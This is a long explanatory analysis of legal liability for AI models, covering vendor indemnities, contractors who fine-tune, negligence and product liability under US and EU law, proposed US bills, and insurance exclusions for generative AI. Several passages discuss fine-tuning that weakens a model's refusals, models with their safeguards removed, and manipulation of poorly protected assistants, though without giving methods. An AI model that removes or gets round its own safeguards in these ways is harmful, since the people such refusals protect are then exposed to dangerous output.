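IBM has offered an uncapped indemnity for intellectual property claims over the output of its Granite models when customers use them on watsonx.ai, its AI platform. IBM also publishes Granite under Apache 2.0, and a company that downloads this free copy gets the same weights but no indemnity. Because IBM sells watsonx.ai both as a cloud service and as software for customers' own data centres, a customer that leaves IBM's cloud can stay covered if its order extends the indemnity to the installed version. A customer that fine-tunes the model would probably be only partly covered, because IBM's general terms exclude claims caused by the customer's own content. IBM would remain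 responsible for what it trained into Granite, but not for what the customer added.

Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary, comes closest to covering real self-hosting. Customers run its Enterprise Linux AI product on their own servers, and the subscription came with Granite models, an intellectual property indemnity for them, and fine-tuning tools. Software companies commonly exclude changes they didn't make, though it would be strange if using Red Hat's own tools voided the indemnity. A buyer should ask Red Hat to confirm in the contract that faults in the original weights stay covered after fine-tuning.

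NVIDIA AI Enterprise is a paid subscription for running models on a customer's own machines or in the cloud. It provides security updates and support. Support obliges NVIDIA to help repair the software, but the customer bears the cost of a lawsuit unless NVIDIA has separately agreed to indemnify it. NVIDIA's packages can contain other developers' models. If a package contains Llama, Meta's licence still applies to the weights, and the customer must still indemnify Meta.

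The French developer Mistral releases some models under Apache 2.0 and restricts others to research or to smaller businesses. Larger companies need a commercial licence for the restricted models, and often buy one so they can fine-tune a model and run it themselves. The licence permits this, but it protects them against a publisher's lawsuit only if it also includes an indemnity. The exclusion for modifications then needs careful reading, because fine-tuning is itself a modification. Companies negotiate these licences privately, so a customer can raise both points when discussing the price.

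A specialist host such as Fireworks might promise that its own software doesn't infringe but accept no responsibility for the model, much as AWS does with Qwen. Large customers can sometimes get more, as CoreWeave's infringement indemnity suggests, though CoreWeave was selling computing power, not a model. Even a broad promise will normally end when the customer moves the weights to its own machines, because the host no longer provides the service it agreed to cover.

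Fine-tuning also lowers the value of an indemnity for the original weights. Full cover was worth about $15,000 a year to the marketing agency that kept its filter on. If the agency fine-tunes its model and 60% of the risk then comes from its own data, which the indemnity excludes, the cover is worth about $6,000 a year. A buyer that plans to fine-tune should not pay the full price for it.

### The software company in the middle

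Business customers often expect software vendors to indemnify them, including for software that contains an open-weight model. The vendor may have no indemnity from the model's developer to back its own.

Suppose a software company builds a drafting tool on an Apache-licensed model and sells it to 40 banks. It promises to cover each bank for up to $500,000 in infringement claims. A publisher sues one bank over a copied passage, and the case costs $400,000. The software company reimburses the bank but can recover nothing from the model's developer, which disclaimed all liability.

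The software company may be able to pay one claim, but the claims aren't independent of each other. If the model has memorised a popular handbook, it can copy the same passage for every customer. The company's promises to the 40 banks total $20 million. If it has $3 million in assets and every bank claims the full amount, each bank gets about 15% of what it was promised.

Building on a hosted proprietary model closes only part of this gap. AWS promises to defend "you and your employees, officers, and directors", which covers the software company but not the bank. If the publisher sues only the bank, the software company has to ask AWS to cover the bank's demand for payment. But AWS's promise is for claims in which a third party alleges infringement of "that third party's" rights. The bank's demand involves the publisher's rights, so AWS could refuse.

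The software company has a better argument under OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms. OpenAI covers third-party claims that the customer's use or distribution of output infringes "a third party's" right, and Anthropic's wording is similarly loose. The bank's demand could fit either vendor's wording. A software company that resells AI features should still ask the model vendor to name its customers as protected parties, because a large sum could otherwise depend on whether the clause says "a" or "that" third party.

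The two contracts may also last for different periods. AWS can change its agreement at any time by posting a new version, and customers accept the change by continuing to use the service. If the software company has signed a three-year contract with the bank, its own protection could shrink in the first year while its promise to the bank stays the same. If companies have told clients that OpenAI indemnifies their output, ConductAtlas advises them to check whether the exclusions make that claim inaccurate.

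A careful software company can promise only what it controls. It might cover its own code and fine-tuning data without a cap, cover faults in the original model up to a modest sum, and tell the bank which model it uses. It could instead exclude infringing output from its indemnity entirely, but the bank would then bear the loss. Capped cover for the original model seems fairer, because the bank usually knows even less about the model than the software company does.

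### Contractors who fine-tune for a client

Most companies in the Menlo Ventures survey that did post-training relied on outside partners for at least some of it. Because a vendor's indemnity excludes modifications such as fine-tuning, the contract with the partner that does the fine-tuning becomes more important.

AWS's published standard terms for consulting cover AI projects that use third-party models. AWS promises professional work by skilled staff and remains responsible for its subcontractors. If the work falls short of that standard, the client must complain within 90 days of the work, and AWS will either redo it or refund the fee. The client has no other remedy for that failure. The client alone is responsible for testing and deploying what AWS delivers. A negotiated order can change some of these terms.

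Suppose the insurer pays $120,000 for a fine-tuned letter-writing model. Seven months later it discovers that the model has been misstating an appeal deadline, which costs the insurer $700,000 in compensation. Even if the contractor was careless, the insurer gets nothing under these terms because the 90 days are over. If it had noticed the error within 90 days, it would have received a refund of at most $120,000.

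The terms also don't make clear which licence covers the model itself. AWS licenses the software it writes for clients under Apache 2.0 and the documents under a Creative Commons licence, but fine-tuned weights are not obviously either. If they count as software, the insurer receives its own custom model with Apache's disclaimer attached. The original model's licence also continues to apply, so a contractor that fine-tunes Llama can't free its client from Meta's terms.

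If AWS consultants fine-tune one of Amazon's own models for the insurer, the parties could dispute whether the output indemnity still applies. The indemnity excludes infringement caused by changes that "you" made, and the insurer could say that Amazon's own staff made them. But under the customer agreement, a customer is deemed to have taken any action that it permits another person to take in connection with the agreement. AWS could use that clause to attribute its consultants' work to the insurer. A court might well reject that argument, but the insurer can prevent the dispute by adding a sentence to the order stating that the consultants' changes don't count as its own.

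A client can also become liable to its contractor for the training data it supplies. Material that a client gives AWS for a project counts as the client's content. If an insurer hands over letters that quote a copyrighted handbook and the publisher sues AWS, the insurer has to defend AWS. A smaller contractor would probably want the same promise, which is reasonable because the client knows where its letters came from. In return, the client could ask the contractor to accept liability for any data the contractor adds, record which version of the model it started from, and test whether fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals.

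### Passing duties down the chain

Vendors often make customers responsible for what their own users do. OpenAI withdraws its indemnity if a customer's end users disable or ignore a relevant safety feature, and AWS holds customers responsible for anything their end users do with its services. Customers that use OpenAI's synthetic voice feature must also require their users to follow its rules on consent and disclosure. Lawyers call these flow-down clauses, because each company copies the duties it accepted into its contract with the next one.

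Enterprise contracts pass duties down to customers more reliably than protection. A bank that buys a drafting tool built on another company's model may have to obey the model vendor's usage policy, but it can't claim under that vendor's indemnity because it has no contract with the vendor. An open-weight model may have no vendor indemnity to pass down, while a licence such as Llama's still imposes its duties on everyone who uses the model.

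A flow-down clause is most useful to the software company when it sets the same conditions as the company's own protection from OpenAI. Suppose an employee of the bank turns off a citation feature in the drafting tool, and the tool then copies a publisher's text. OpenAI can refuse to pay the software company. If the software company's promise to the bank also depends on the feature staying on, the bank bears the loss that its employee helped to cause. Otherwise, the software company has to pay the bank out of its own funds. A simpler solution is to build the tool so that customers can't turn the feature off.

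## Liability that contracts cannot remove

Contracts can settle which company ultimately pays for a harm, but they can't take away the claim of an injured person who never agreed to them. In the European Union (EU), that claim is about to become considerably stronger.

### Why the licence does not bind an outsider

In the earlier hospital example, fine-tuning on discharge letters accidentally cut a model's refusals of dangerous drug requests from 95 in 100 to 80 in 100. In this version, the model is Apache-licensed, a contractor did the fine-tuning, and nobody noticed the change. A doctor asks the model to complete a prescription, it supplies a dangerous drug combination, and the doctor signs the prescription. The patient suffers internal bleeding and loses $300,000 in earnings and medical costs.

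Under the doctrine of privity, courts once held that a manufacturer owed care only to the buyer it had a contract with, which worked against people like this patient. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a car owner sue the manufacturer over a faulty wheel, although he had bought the car from a dealer. Courts now generally base the duty of care on foreseeable danger. The patient's claim doesn't come from the licence, so the licence can't limit it.

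The licence and accompanying documents can still serve as evidence. For example, a warning that the model was unsuitable for medical decisions helps to show that the developer took care. A patient who used the assistant directly and clicked to accept its terms does have a contract, and a court then has to decide how much liability those terms can exclude.

### Proving negligence

A person suing for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. The second point often decides the case. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is careless if its cost (*B*) is less than the probability of harm without it (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*).

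Suppose the hospital's doctors make 200 requests a year that the model ought to refuse. The fine-tuning lets through an extra 15%, or 30 dangerous answers. If the staff catch all but one in 300, the extra answers cause 0.1 injuries a year. At $300,000 per injury, *P* × *L* is $30,000 a year. Testing the refusals again and adding a drug filter might cost $5,000, so the contractor was careless not to do both. Courts rarely have such neat numbers, but they often reason this way.

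The hospital is the easiest to sue because it owes its patients a duty of care whatever software it uses. If a doctor signed without checking, the hospital is probably liable as the doctor's employer.

The developer would be the hardest to hold liable, since it didn't know that the assistant existed. The patient would have to name something a careful developer would have done before release, such as testing whether refusals survive ordinary fine-tuning or warning users that they may not. The developer would answer that the contractor and the doctor really caused the harm. But foreseeable carelessness by others doesn't usually excuse an earlier party, and many companies download weights specifically to fine-tune them. Still, no settled standard exists for how durable a refusal should be, so a jury would have little basis for deciding whether the developer had been careful enough.

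Open weights help the patient in one way, by letting the patient's experts download the original model and test it themselves. With a hosted proprietary model, only the vendor can rerun an old version. But the companies still hold the fine-tuned weights and the record of the doctor's request, so the patient would have to demand them in the lawsuit.

Since January 1, 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The statute names modifiers, so it clearly applies to the contractor. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and they can blame one another. The contractor, for example, can argue that the refusals the developer trained into the model were fragile. AB 316 creates no new right to sue, so the patient still has to prove negligence or a defective product.

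### Product liability in the United States

Strict product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness. The patient must show that a business supplied a product that was already defective, and that the defect caused the injury. A product can be defective because the maker built it wrongly, its design is unreasonably dangerous, or it lacks an adequate warning. For a design defect, many states also require proof that a reasonable alternative design existed.

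American courts haven't settled whether a model is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable because the ideas in a book are not a product, but it suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. A patient suing over a model's answer would therefore have a stronger claim based on the model's weak refusals, which are part of its design, than on one wrong sentence.

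Strict liability would probably not apply to the hospital, since American courts generally treat hospitals as service providers. The contractor could argue that custom work for a single client is also a service. The developer could argue that it only supplied a component. A component supplier is generally liable only if the component itself was defective or the supplier substantially helped build it into the finished product.

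### When someone else changed the model

A developer will usually also argue that a later party substantially changed the product. States disagree on whether this defence works when the change was foreseeable. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, which then injured a worker. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer isn't responsible when a third party destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable" that was. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where a teenager lost a hand in a meat grinder after someone had removed its guard, the same court held that the manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn people not to use the grinder without the guard. Under California's standard jury instruction, the defence succeeds only if the change was so extraordinary that the manufacturer couldn't reasonably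 have foreseen it.

A model stripped of its safeguards fits *Robinson* closely, because someone has deliberately disabled the safety feature. In New York, the original developer would have a good defence to every claim except failure to warn. In California, the developer would struggle to argue that the removal was extraordinary, because people openly advertise such models.

*Robinson* is a poor fit for the hospital's model. The contractor used the weights in a way the developer had invited, and the refusals weakened as a side effect. This is more like a machine guard that comes loose whenever the owner oils the machine, which is arguably a fault in the guard.

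The result then depends on how the patient describes the defect. The original model answered 5 of the 100 dangerous requests and the fine-tuned one answers 20, so fine-tuning accounts for 15 of the 20 dangerous answers, or 75%. If the patient says the defect is the model's willingness to answer, the developer can reply that it probably arose after release. The patient has a stronger case if the defect is that the refusals weaken under ordinary fine-tuning, because that weakness was in the weights from the start. But the patient may then have to prove that the developer could have built more durable refusals at a reasonable cost.

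### The European Union's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. A directive binds governments, so someone harmed by a product would sue under the national law that implements it. The previous directive, from 1985, still governs older products and doesn't mention software. If a company launches an AI assistant in January 2027 using weights released in 2025, the new rules apply to the company, but the developer of the weights can argue that the old rules still apply to them.

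The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) includes software in its new definition of a product. Its recitals, which explain the articles, mention AI systems by name. They cover software whether a customer stores it on a device or uses it through the cloud, but exclude information, such as the content of an e-book or mere source code. A developer's argument that a file of weights is only information, since it does nothing until another program runs it, would seem weak. The weights determine what the running system does, and even an intangible item can be a "component" of a product.

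Defendants have a better argument when the claim is about wrong advice. In *KRONE* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper wasn't a defective product just because its health column told readers to leave horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. An AI assistant's answer is also advice, but the assistant produces it by running software, and the recitals expressly cover damage that software causes through its execution. A court could well treat an assistant's failure to refuse a request as a defect in the program.

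#### The exemption for free and open-source software

The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Many open-weight models may not count as free and open-source software, which the recitals describe as having openly shared source code that anyone may run, study, change and redistribute. Llama arguably doesn't qualify because its licence bans some uses. It is less clear whether a model under Apache 2.0 qualifies if its developer keeps the training data and training code private.

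For the second part, posting software in an open repository isn't commercial by itself, and supply by a non-profit organisation normally isn't either. But a company can act commercially without charging, for example when it gives products away in a sponsorship campaign. A university that posts weights for other researchers is almost certainly exempt. Moonshot probably isn't, because it sells access to the same models it gives away. NVIDIA is a harder case because it may earn nothing directly from an open model that helps it sell chips. A recital in another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, treats an intention to make money from related services as a sign of commercial activity. If courts take the same approach, few large companies will be exempt.

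A deploying company that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, though the original maker is not. A business also counts as a manufacturer if it has a product designed for it, develops one for its own use, or puts its own name on someone else's. The hospital could therefore be the manufacturer of its own assistant.

| Party | When it is liable under the Directive | A possible defence |
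|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its weights are a defective product or component, and it released them commercially | The defect probably did not exist at release |
| Modifier | It substantially modified the product, then supplied it or put it into service | The defect concerns a part it did not change |
| Deploying company | It made the finished product, had it made or put its name on it | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time |
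| Importer | It brought a product from a manufacturer outside the EU onto the EU market | The defect probably did not exist when it did so |

The importer rule lets people injured by Chinese or American models sue a company in Europe. For certain products, member states may abolish the defence that a defect was undiscoverable.

#### Who can claim, and for what

Only individuals have claims under the Directive, although their heirs, an insurer that has paid them, or a representative group can bring the case. The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used only for work, and loss of data not used professionally. An injured person can recover the resulting lost income and other costs, and national law can't cap the total.

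Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't by themselves give anyone a claim. A delivery driver burned by a boiler could claim, but the factory could not claim for its lost production. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool would have to claim under another law.

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this easier. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to do so. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the person only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals give the example of having to explain how an AI system works internally. The company can rebut these presumptions.

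A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce a company's liability. If an outsider manipulates a badly protected AI assistant into sending a patient dangerous instructions, the company that supplied the assistant can still owe the patient full compensation. The patient must show that the weak protection made the assistant less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

#### Testing the fine-tuned model in the EU

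Under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer. Product safety law sometimes defines which changes are substantial. Where it doesn't, a change is substantial if it meets two conditions, whatever the modifier intended. It must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and it must increase the risk or change the hazard.

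The contractor's fine-tuning increased the risk, since dangerous answers rose from 5 to 20 in every 100. It is less certain that the change was unforeseen, and if the developer's risk assessment anticipated that hospitals would adapt the model for clinical writing, the modification may not be substantial. This is slightly perverse, because a developer that anticipates modifications finds it harder to shift responsibility to the modifier. Even if the modification is not substantial, the contractor could be liable as the maker of the finished assistant.

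The licence may also leave the developer liable for other people's modifications. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and the manufacturer then remains liable for defects that the modification causes. Apache 2.0 gives everyone permission to modify the work, so on a literal reading the developer has authorised every fine-tuned version, including those that remove the model's refusals. The recitals suggest a narrower reading, at least for added components, because a manufacturer doesn't consent to an addition merely by making it possible or by not prohibiting it. Apache 2.0 goes further than not prohibiting changes, since it expressly permits them, but this is still much less than approving a particular change.

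A court would probably hesitate to hold developers liable for whatever third parties do to their weights. Guardrail clauses could still help developers defend against such claims, even if the clauses are never enforced. A developer that forbids users to weaken safeguards can at least show that it never consented to a version with the safeguards removed. NVIDIA gave up that evidence when it dropped its guardrail clause.

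If the original weights count as a separate product or component, the developer can also try to prove that the defect probably didn't exist at release. The 75% figure would support that argument, but the patient would again answer that the refusals were already fragile at release.

#### Recourse between the companies

If several companies are liable for the same harm, the patient can collect the full compensation from any of them. The company that pays can seek reimbursement from the others under national law. The ban on excluding liability by contract applies only "in relation to the injured person". The disclaimer in an MIT license therefore can't block the patient's claim against the developer, but it may still block the hospital's claim for reimbursement.

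The Directive expressly protects one such waiver. A manufacturer that builds software into its product can't recover from the software's maker if it agreed to waive that right and the maker was a small enterprise at the time. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets, counting linked companies. The Directive otherwise leaves recourse to national law, so the validity of a waiver in favour of a bigger developer, such as Meta or Moonshot, probably depends on national rules about unfair standard terms, such as Germany's. However, the express protection for small enterprises could imply that waivers in favour of bigger developers are void.

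The Directive does not clearly stop a developer from enforcing a licensee's indemnity. If a patient injured by a Llama model wins €300,000 from Meta, Meta can pay the patient and then demand the money from the hospital under the Llama licence, though the hospital may dispute whether the indemnity covers Meta's own negligence. The patient is paid either way, and the party with the less favourable contract terms bears the cost.

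### The AI Act's rules on modifiers

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties and fines but does not give injured people a right to claim damages. A breach of the Act can still support a claim under the Product Liability Directive, because courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered.

A company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a model provider's duties only in exceptional cases. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens when the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needed about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,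 so the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning that model on 10,000 letters of 500 tokens each, with three passes through the data, takes about 6.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, a millionth of the original training.

Companies often don't know how much computing power the developer used. According to the law firm Freshfields, companies that can't estimate it should use a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose systemic risk (broadly, the most capable ones) and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The hospital's fine-tuning uses less than 1/5,000 of the lower figure.

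Gomes (2026) objects in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the one-third rule misses the removal of a model's refusals, which takes almost no computing power. The objection is largely right, but the threshold is only an indication. The law firm CMS points out in *General-purpose AI models* that the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could argue that removing a very capable model's refusals increases its systemic risk, however little computing power the change took. That argument would be harder to make about a smaller model, and most companies will rely on the one-third rule.

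The original developer normally keeps its duties when another company builds the model into a product for the EU. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes an exception for developers that explicitly exclude the EU market. Meta's Llama 4 policy does not license multimodal models to companies based in the EU, but it allows customers there to use products that contain them. It is doubtful that this partial ban counts as excluding the EU market.

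#### Supply-chain agreements after the 2026 amendments

Other rules apply to high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants. A company becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system into one. The final text of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, requires the initial provider to give the new provider technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and grant targeted access for testing. The initial provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

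The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with each supplier that sets out the information and technical help the provider needs to comply. The 2026 text adds AI models to the list of supplied items. It exempts tools and components released under a free and open-source licence, but not general-purpose models.

Companies that download a model's weights can find it hard to get the agreement they need with its developer. Suppose a recruitment company builds a screening tool on an Apache-licensed language model. The developer may never have heard of the company, and the Apache licence doesn't require the developer to provide information or help. The company can ask the developer for a separate agreement, or get the model from a host or reseller willing to sign one. It isn't clear that an agreement with a reseller would be enough if the reseller knows no more about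 the model's training than the company does.

The company has some time to solve the problem, because the duties don't start until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

An amendment that applies from December 2, 2026 bans supplying a system that can foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child abuse material, unless the system has reasonable safeguards. If the system isn't intended for that purpose, the ban covers only material that users can produce without "significant technical modification". The European Union lists refusal training and filters among the possible safeguards, and accepts that the right response to misuse depends partly on whether the release was open-source. A developer could argue that retraining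 a model to remove its refusals is a significant modification, but that argument is weaker if a user can do it in minutes with a ready-made tool.

### Proposals in the United States

None of the federal bills below is law. The most detailed is the AI LEAD Act, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill's status as introduced. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

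The bill would let people and companies sue AI developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises and defective products. It covers financial and reputational injury as well as physical harm, so it is much wider than the EU Directive. It has no exemption for open weights.

A deployer, meaning anyone who uses or operates the system, would be liable as a developer if it made a "substantial modification". This is a deliberate change that alters the system's purpose, function or design and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. The contractor fine-tuned the model deliberately, though it did not intend the effect on refusals. But the Apache licence authorised the fine-tuning, so it probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification, and the developer would remain exposed. A Llama model with its safeguards removed is a closer case,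 because Meta forbids removing them but would find it hard to deny anticipating that some people will. Even a substantial modification protects the developer from strict liability only for harm that the modification "solely" caused.

The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm the system causes. This could defeat the MIT licence's disclaimer and let a licensee that lost money through a defective model sue the developer. The developer would argue that excluding liability for a free model is reasonable. The bill doesn't expressly ban indemnities from licensees, but it gives a deployer that pays for the developer's fault a right to recover from the developer. Meta's indemnity would instead require the deployer to reimburse Meta, so a court might treat it as a waiver of that right.

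American deployers of Chinese models would also risk being held liable to the same extent as the developer if a court has no power over the developer or the developer can't pay. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before offering a model there, but a deployer might still struggle to collect money from a developer in China.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's *RISE Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would instead give developers immunity from civil liability for errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish documents about the model, including its hidden instructions and the guidance they gave to human raters. The professional would still have a duty to check the output, according to the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation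 to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). The injured patient could therefore sue the hospital but probably not a developer that met the conditions. The American Institute of Physics' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no co-sponsors and no action on the bill after its introduction on June 12, 2025. The bill will lapse at the same time as the AI LEAD Act.

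The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and would leave stronger state laws in place. For open weights, much would depend on how any final text treats actions that a model takes only after someone else has retrained it.

Campaigners on AI risk are also offering draft bills to state legislatures. One from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat the developer of a frontier model (one of the most advanced) as its manufacturer unless a third party has substantially altered the model. That exception may be more generous to open-weight developers than the "solely" test in the AI LEAD Act, depending on what counts as substantial alteration. The group's separate strict liability bill would ban liability waivers and void any contract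 that requires others to indemnify a frontier developer. If a state passed it and Meta counted as such a developer, the indemnity in the Llama licence would be void there.

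## What insurance covers and excludes

A company that owes damages or an indemnity may be unable to pay without insurance. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from general liability insurance, the policy most businesses rely on when someone is hurt.

### Which policy pays for which loss

The law firm Fenwick explains in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* that cover usually depends on the legal nature of the claim, not the technology behind it. One faulty model can therefore lead to claims under several policies.

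General liability insurance covers claims for bodily injury and property damage, which the standard American form calls Coverage A. If the maintenance assistant's wrong boiler setting burns a delivery driver, the software company would claim under Coverage A, and the insurer would normally pay for the company's lawyers too. Coverage B is for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and some invasions of privacy. It covers copyright infringement only in the company's own advertisements.

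Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, pays when a mistake in a company's service costs a customer money. If the wrong setting had slowed the factory's production for a month but damaged nothing, general liability insurance usually wouldn't apply, so the software company would need an E&O policy.

Cyber insurance covers data breaches, including the cost of investigating them and notifying the people affected. A wrong answer from an AI model doesn't usually qualify. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* classes it as an operational error, which fits technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance better, though payment isn't certain. In *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, the insurer Chubb similarly treats a chatbot's leak of personal information as a cyber incident, but says incorrect advice from a chatbot may cause an E&O loss.

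| What happened | Policy most likely to apply |
|---|---|
| A wrong instruction injures a visitor | General liability |
| A wrong answer costs a customer money | Professional (E&O) |
| A chatbot reveals customers' records | Cyber |
| Rejected job applicants sue an employer over a biased screening tool | Employment practices liability |
| Shareholders sue over exaggerated claims about a company's AI | Directors' and officers' liability |
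| Generated text copies a novel | E&O or media liability, if the policy includes infringement |

Fenwick warns that even a company with all of these policies may not be covered for some events, because insurers are narrowing each type independently.

### Silent cover

Insurance lawyers call cover "silent" when a policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. The driver's burn is a bodily injury, and an older general liability policy treats it the same whether or not a model suggested the boiler setting. The software company would probably be covered, even though the insurer didn't consider language models when it set the premium.

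Coverage can still be disputed when a policy doesn't mention AI. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They point out that the parties may disagree about whether AI caused the loss, was the tool someone used to cause it, was the product that failed, or was merely in the background, and a different policy can apply in each case.

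Insurers also have reasons to dislike silent cover. They may be collecting too little premium for the risk, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that they can't easily learn from AI losses scattered across many kinds of policy. They had the same trouble with cyberattacks. After the 2017 NotPetya malware led to claims under policies that weren't written with such attacks in mind, the insurance market Lloyd's of London told its members to explicitly cover or exclude cyber losses.

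### The three ISO endorsements

Most American general liability insurers base their policies on forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In July 2025, ISO published endorsements (added pages that change a policy) for generative AI, for use from January 2026. Each insurer decides whether to attach one.

| Endorsement | Policy it changes | What it removes if the claim arises out of generative AI |
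|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and finished work | Bodily injury and property damage |

If its policy included the CG 40 47 endorsement, the software company would have no cover for the burned driver's claim. CG 40 48 would leave that cover in place but exclude libel claims over the assistant's output.

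The Insurance Services Office's CG 40 48, published as *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". Its CG 35 08 uses an identical definition, and Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* quotes the same words from CG 40 47. Any language model fits this definition, whether the company rents it, fine-tunes it or runs downloaded weights. The law firm Lathrop GPM, in *The AI Coverage Gap*, also reads the exclusions as applying to both in-house and third-party tools.

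It is harder to say whether an exclusion for generative AI applies to a system that only scores job applicants, or passes and fails parts on a production line. A plain scoring tool should probably remain covered, because courts usually read an ambiguous exclusion against the insurer that wrote it. An insurer could call the score a "response", but then almost every trained system would be generative and the word "generative" would add nothing to the exclusion.

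### Why "arising out of" reaches further than "caused by"

Suppose a factory engineer had to check the assistant's boiler setting but approved it without looking. If the policy excluded injuries "caused by" generative AI, the software company could argue that the engineer's carelessness was the main cause. The phrase "arising out of" makes that argument much weaker, because the insurer only has to show that the injury resulted partly from the model's answer, even if other causes mattered more.

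In *Acceptance Insurance v. Syufy Enterprises* (1999), a California appeals court read "arising out of" as requiring only a "minimal causal connection or incidental relationship". A faulty roof hatch had injured a contractor's worker during a job on a building, and the court held that the injury arose out of the contractor's work even though that work hadn't made the hatch faulty. However, the clause in that case granted cover, and courts tend to read exclusions more narrowly.

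The phrase must have some limit. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes Matt Levin of the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, who says the exclusion could apply to a contractor who uses AI for a single estimate if that work "contributes to a later claim". If a model only wrote the invoice for a boiler repair and a bad weld later burst, the model did not contribute to the claim, and the insurer should pay. Lathrop GPM is more pessimistic and warns that even incidental use may be enough to trigger the exclusion.

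The ISO wording also doesn't specify whose use of AI triggers the exclusion, so a shop that has never used a model could lose cover because a supplier used one to write a product's safety instructions. Haynes Boone, a law firm that advises policyholders, quotes an exclusion from another policy that applies only to use "by the 'insured'". The firm still calls it incredibly broad, because it excludes claims "in any way involving" such use, and advises buyers to negotiate.

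### W. R. Berkley's broader exclusion

The insurer W. R. Berkley has written what it calls an absolute exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions (E&O), and fiduciary policies. It excludes coverage for claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity", as quoted in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents.

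Because the exclusion extends to "alleged" AI use, Berkley could try to refuse to pay even for an accountant's defence against a client who wrongly claims that a chatbot prepared the accounts. The exclusion also applies to a policyholder's failure to spot AI content made by somebody else, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). An accountant who never used AI could therefore lose cover for missing a supplier's AI-forged invoice. The ISO forms wouldn't affect that claim, because they change general liability policies, which usually don't cover purely financial losses like the client's.

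Leung and colleagues counted 39 of their 55 threats as excluded under Berkley's form and only 3 under ISO's. The real difference is smaller, because the ISO count includes only threats that the published text captures directly, and they expect ISO's endorsements to apply much more broadly in practice.

Definitions of AI also vary. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* describes one insurer that defines AI as any machine-based system that turns input data into predictions, content or decisions. That definition would include the scoring tool and software that many companies have used for years.

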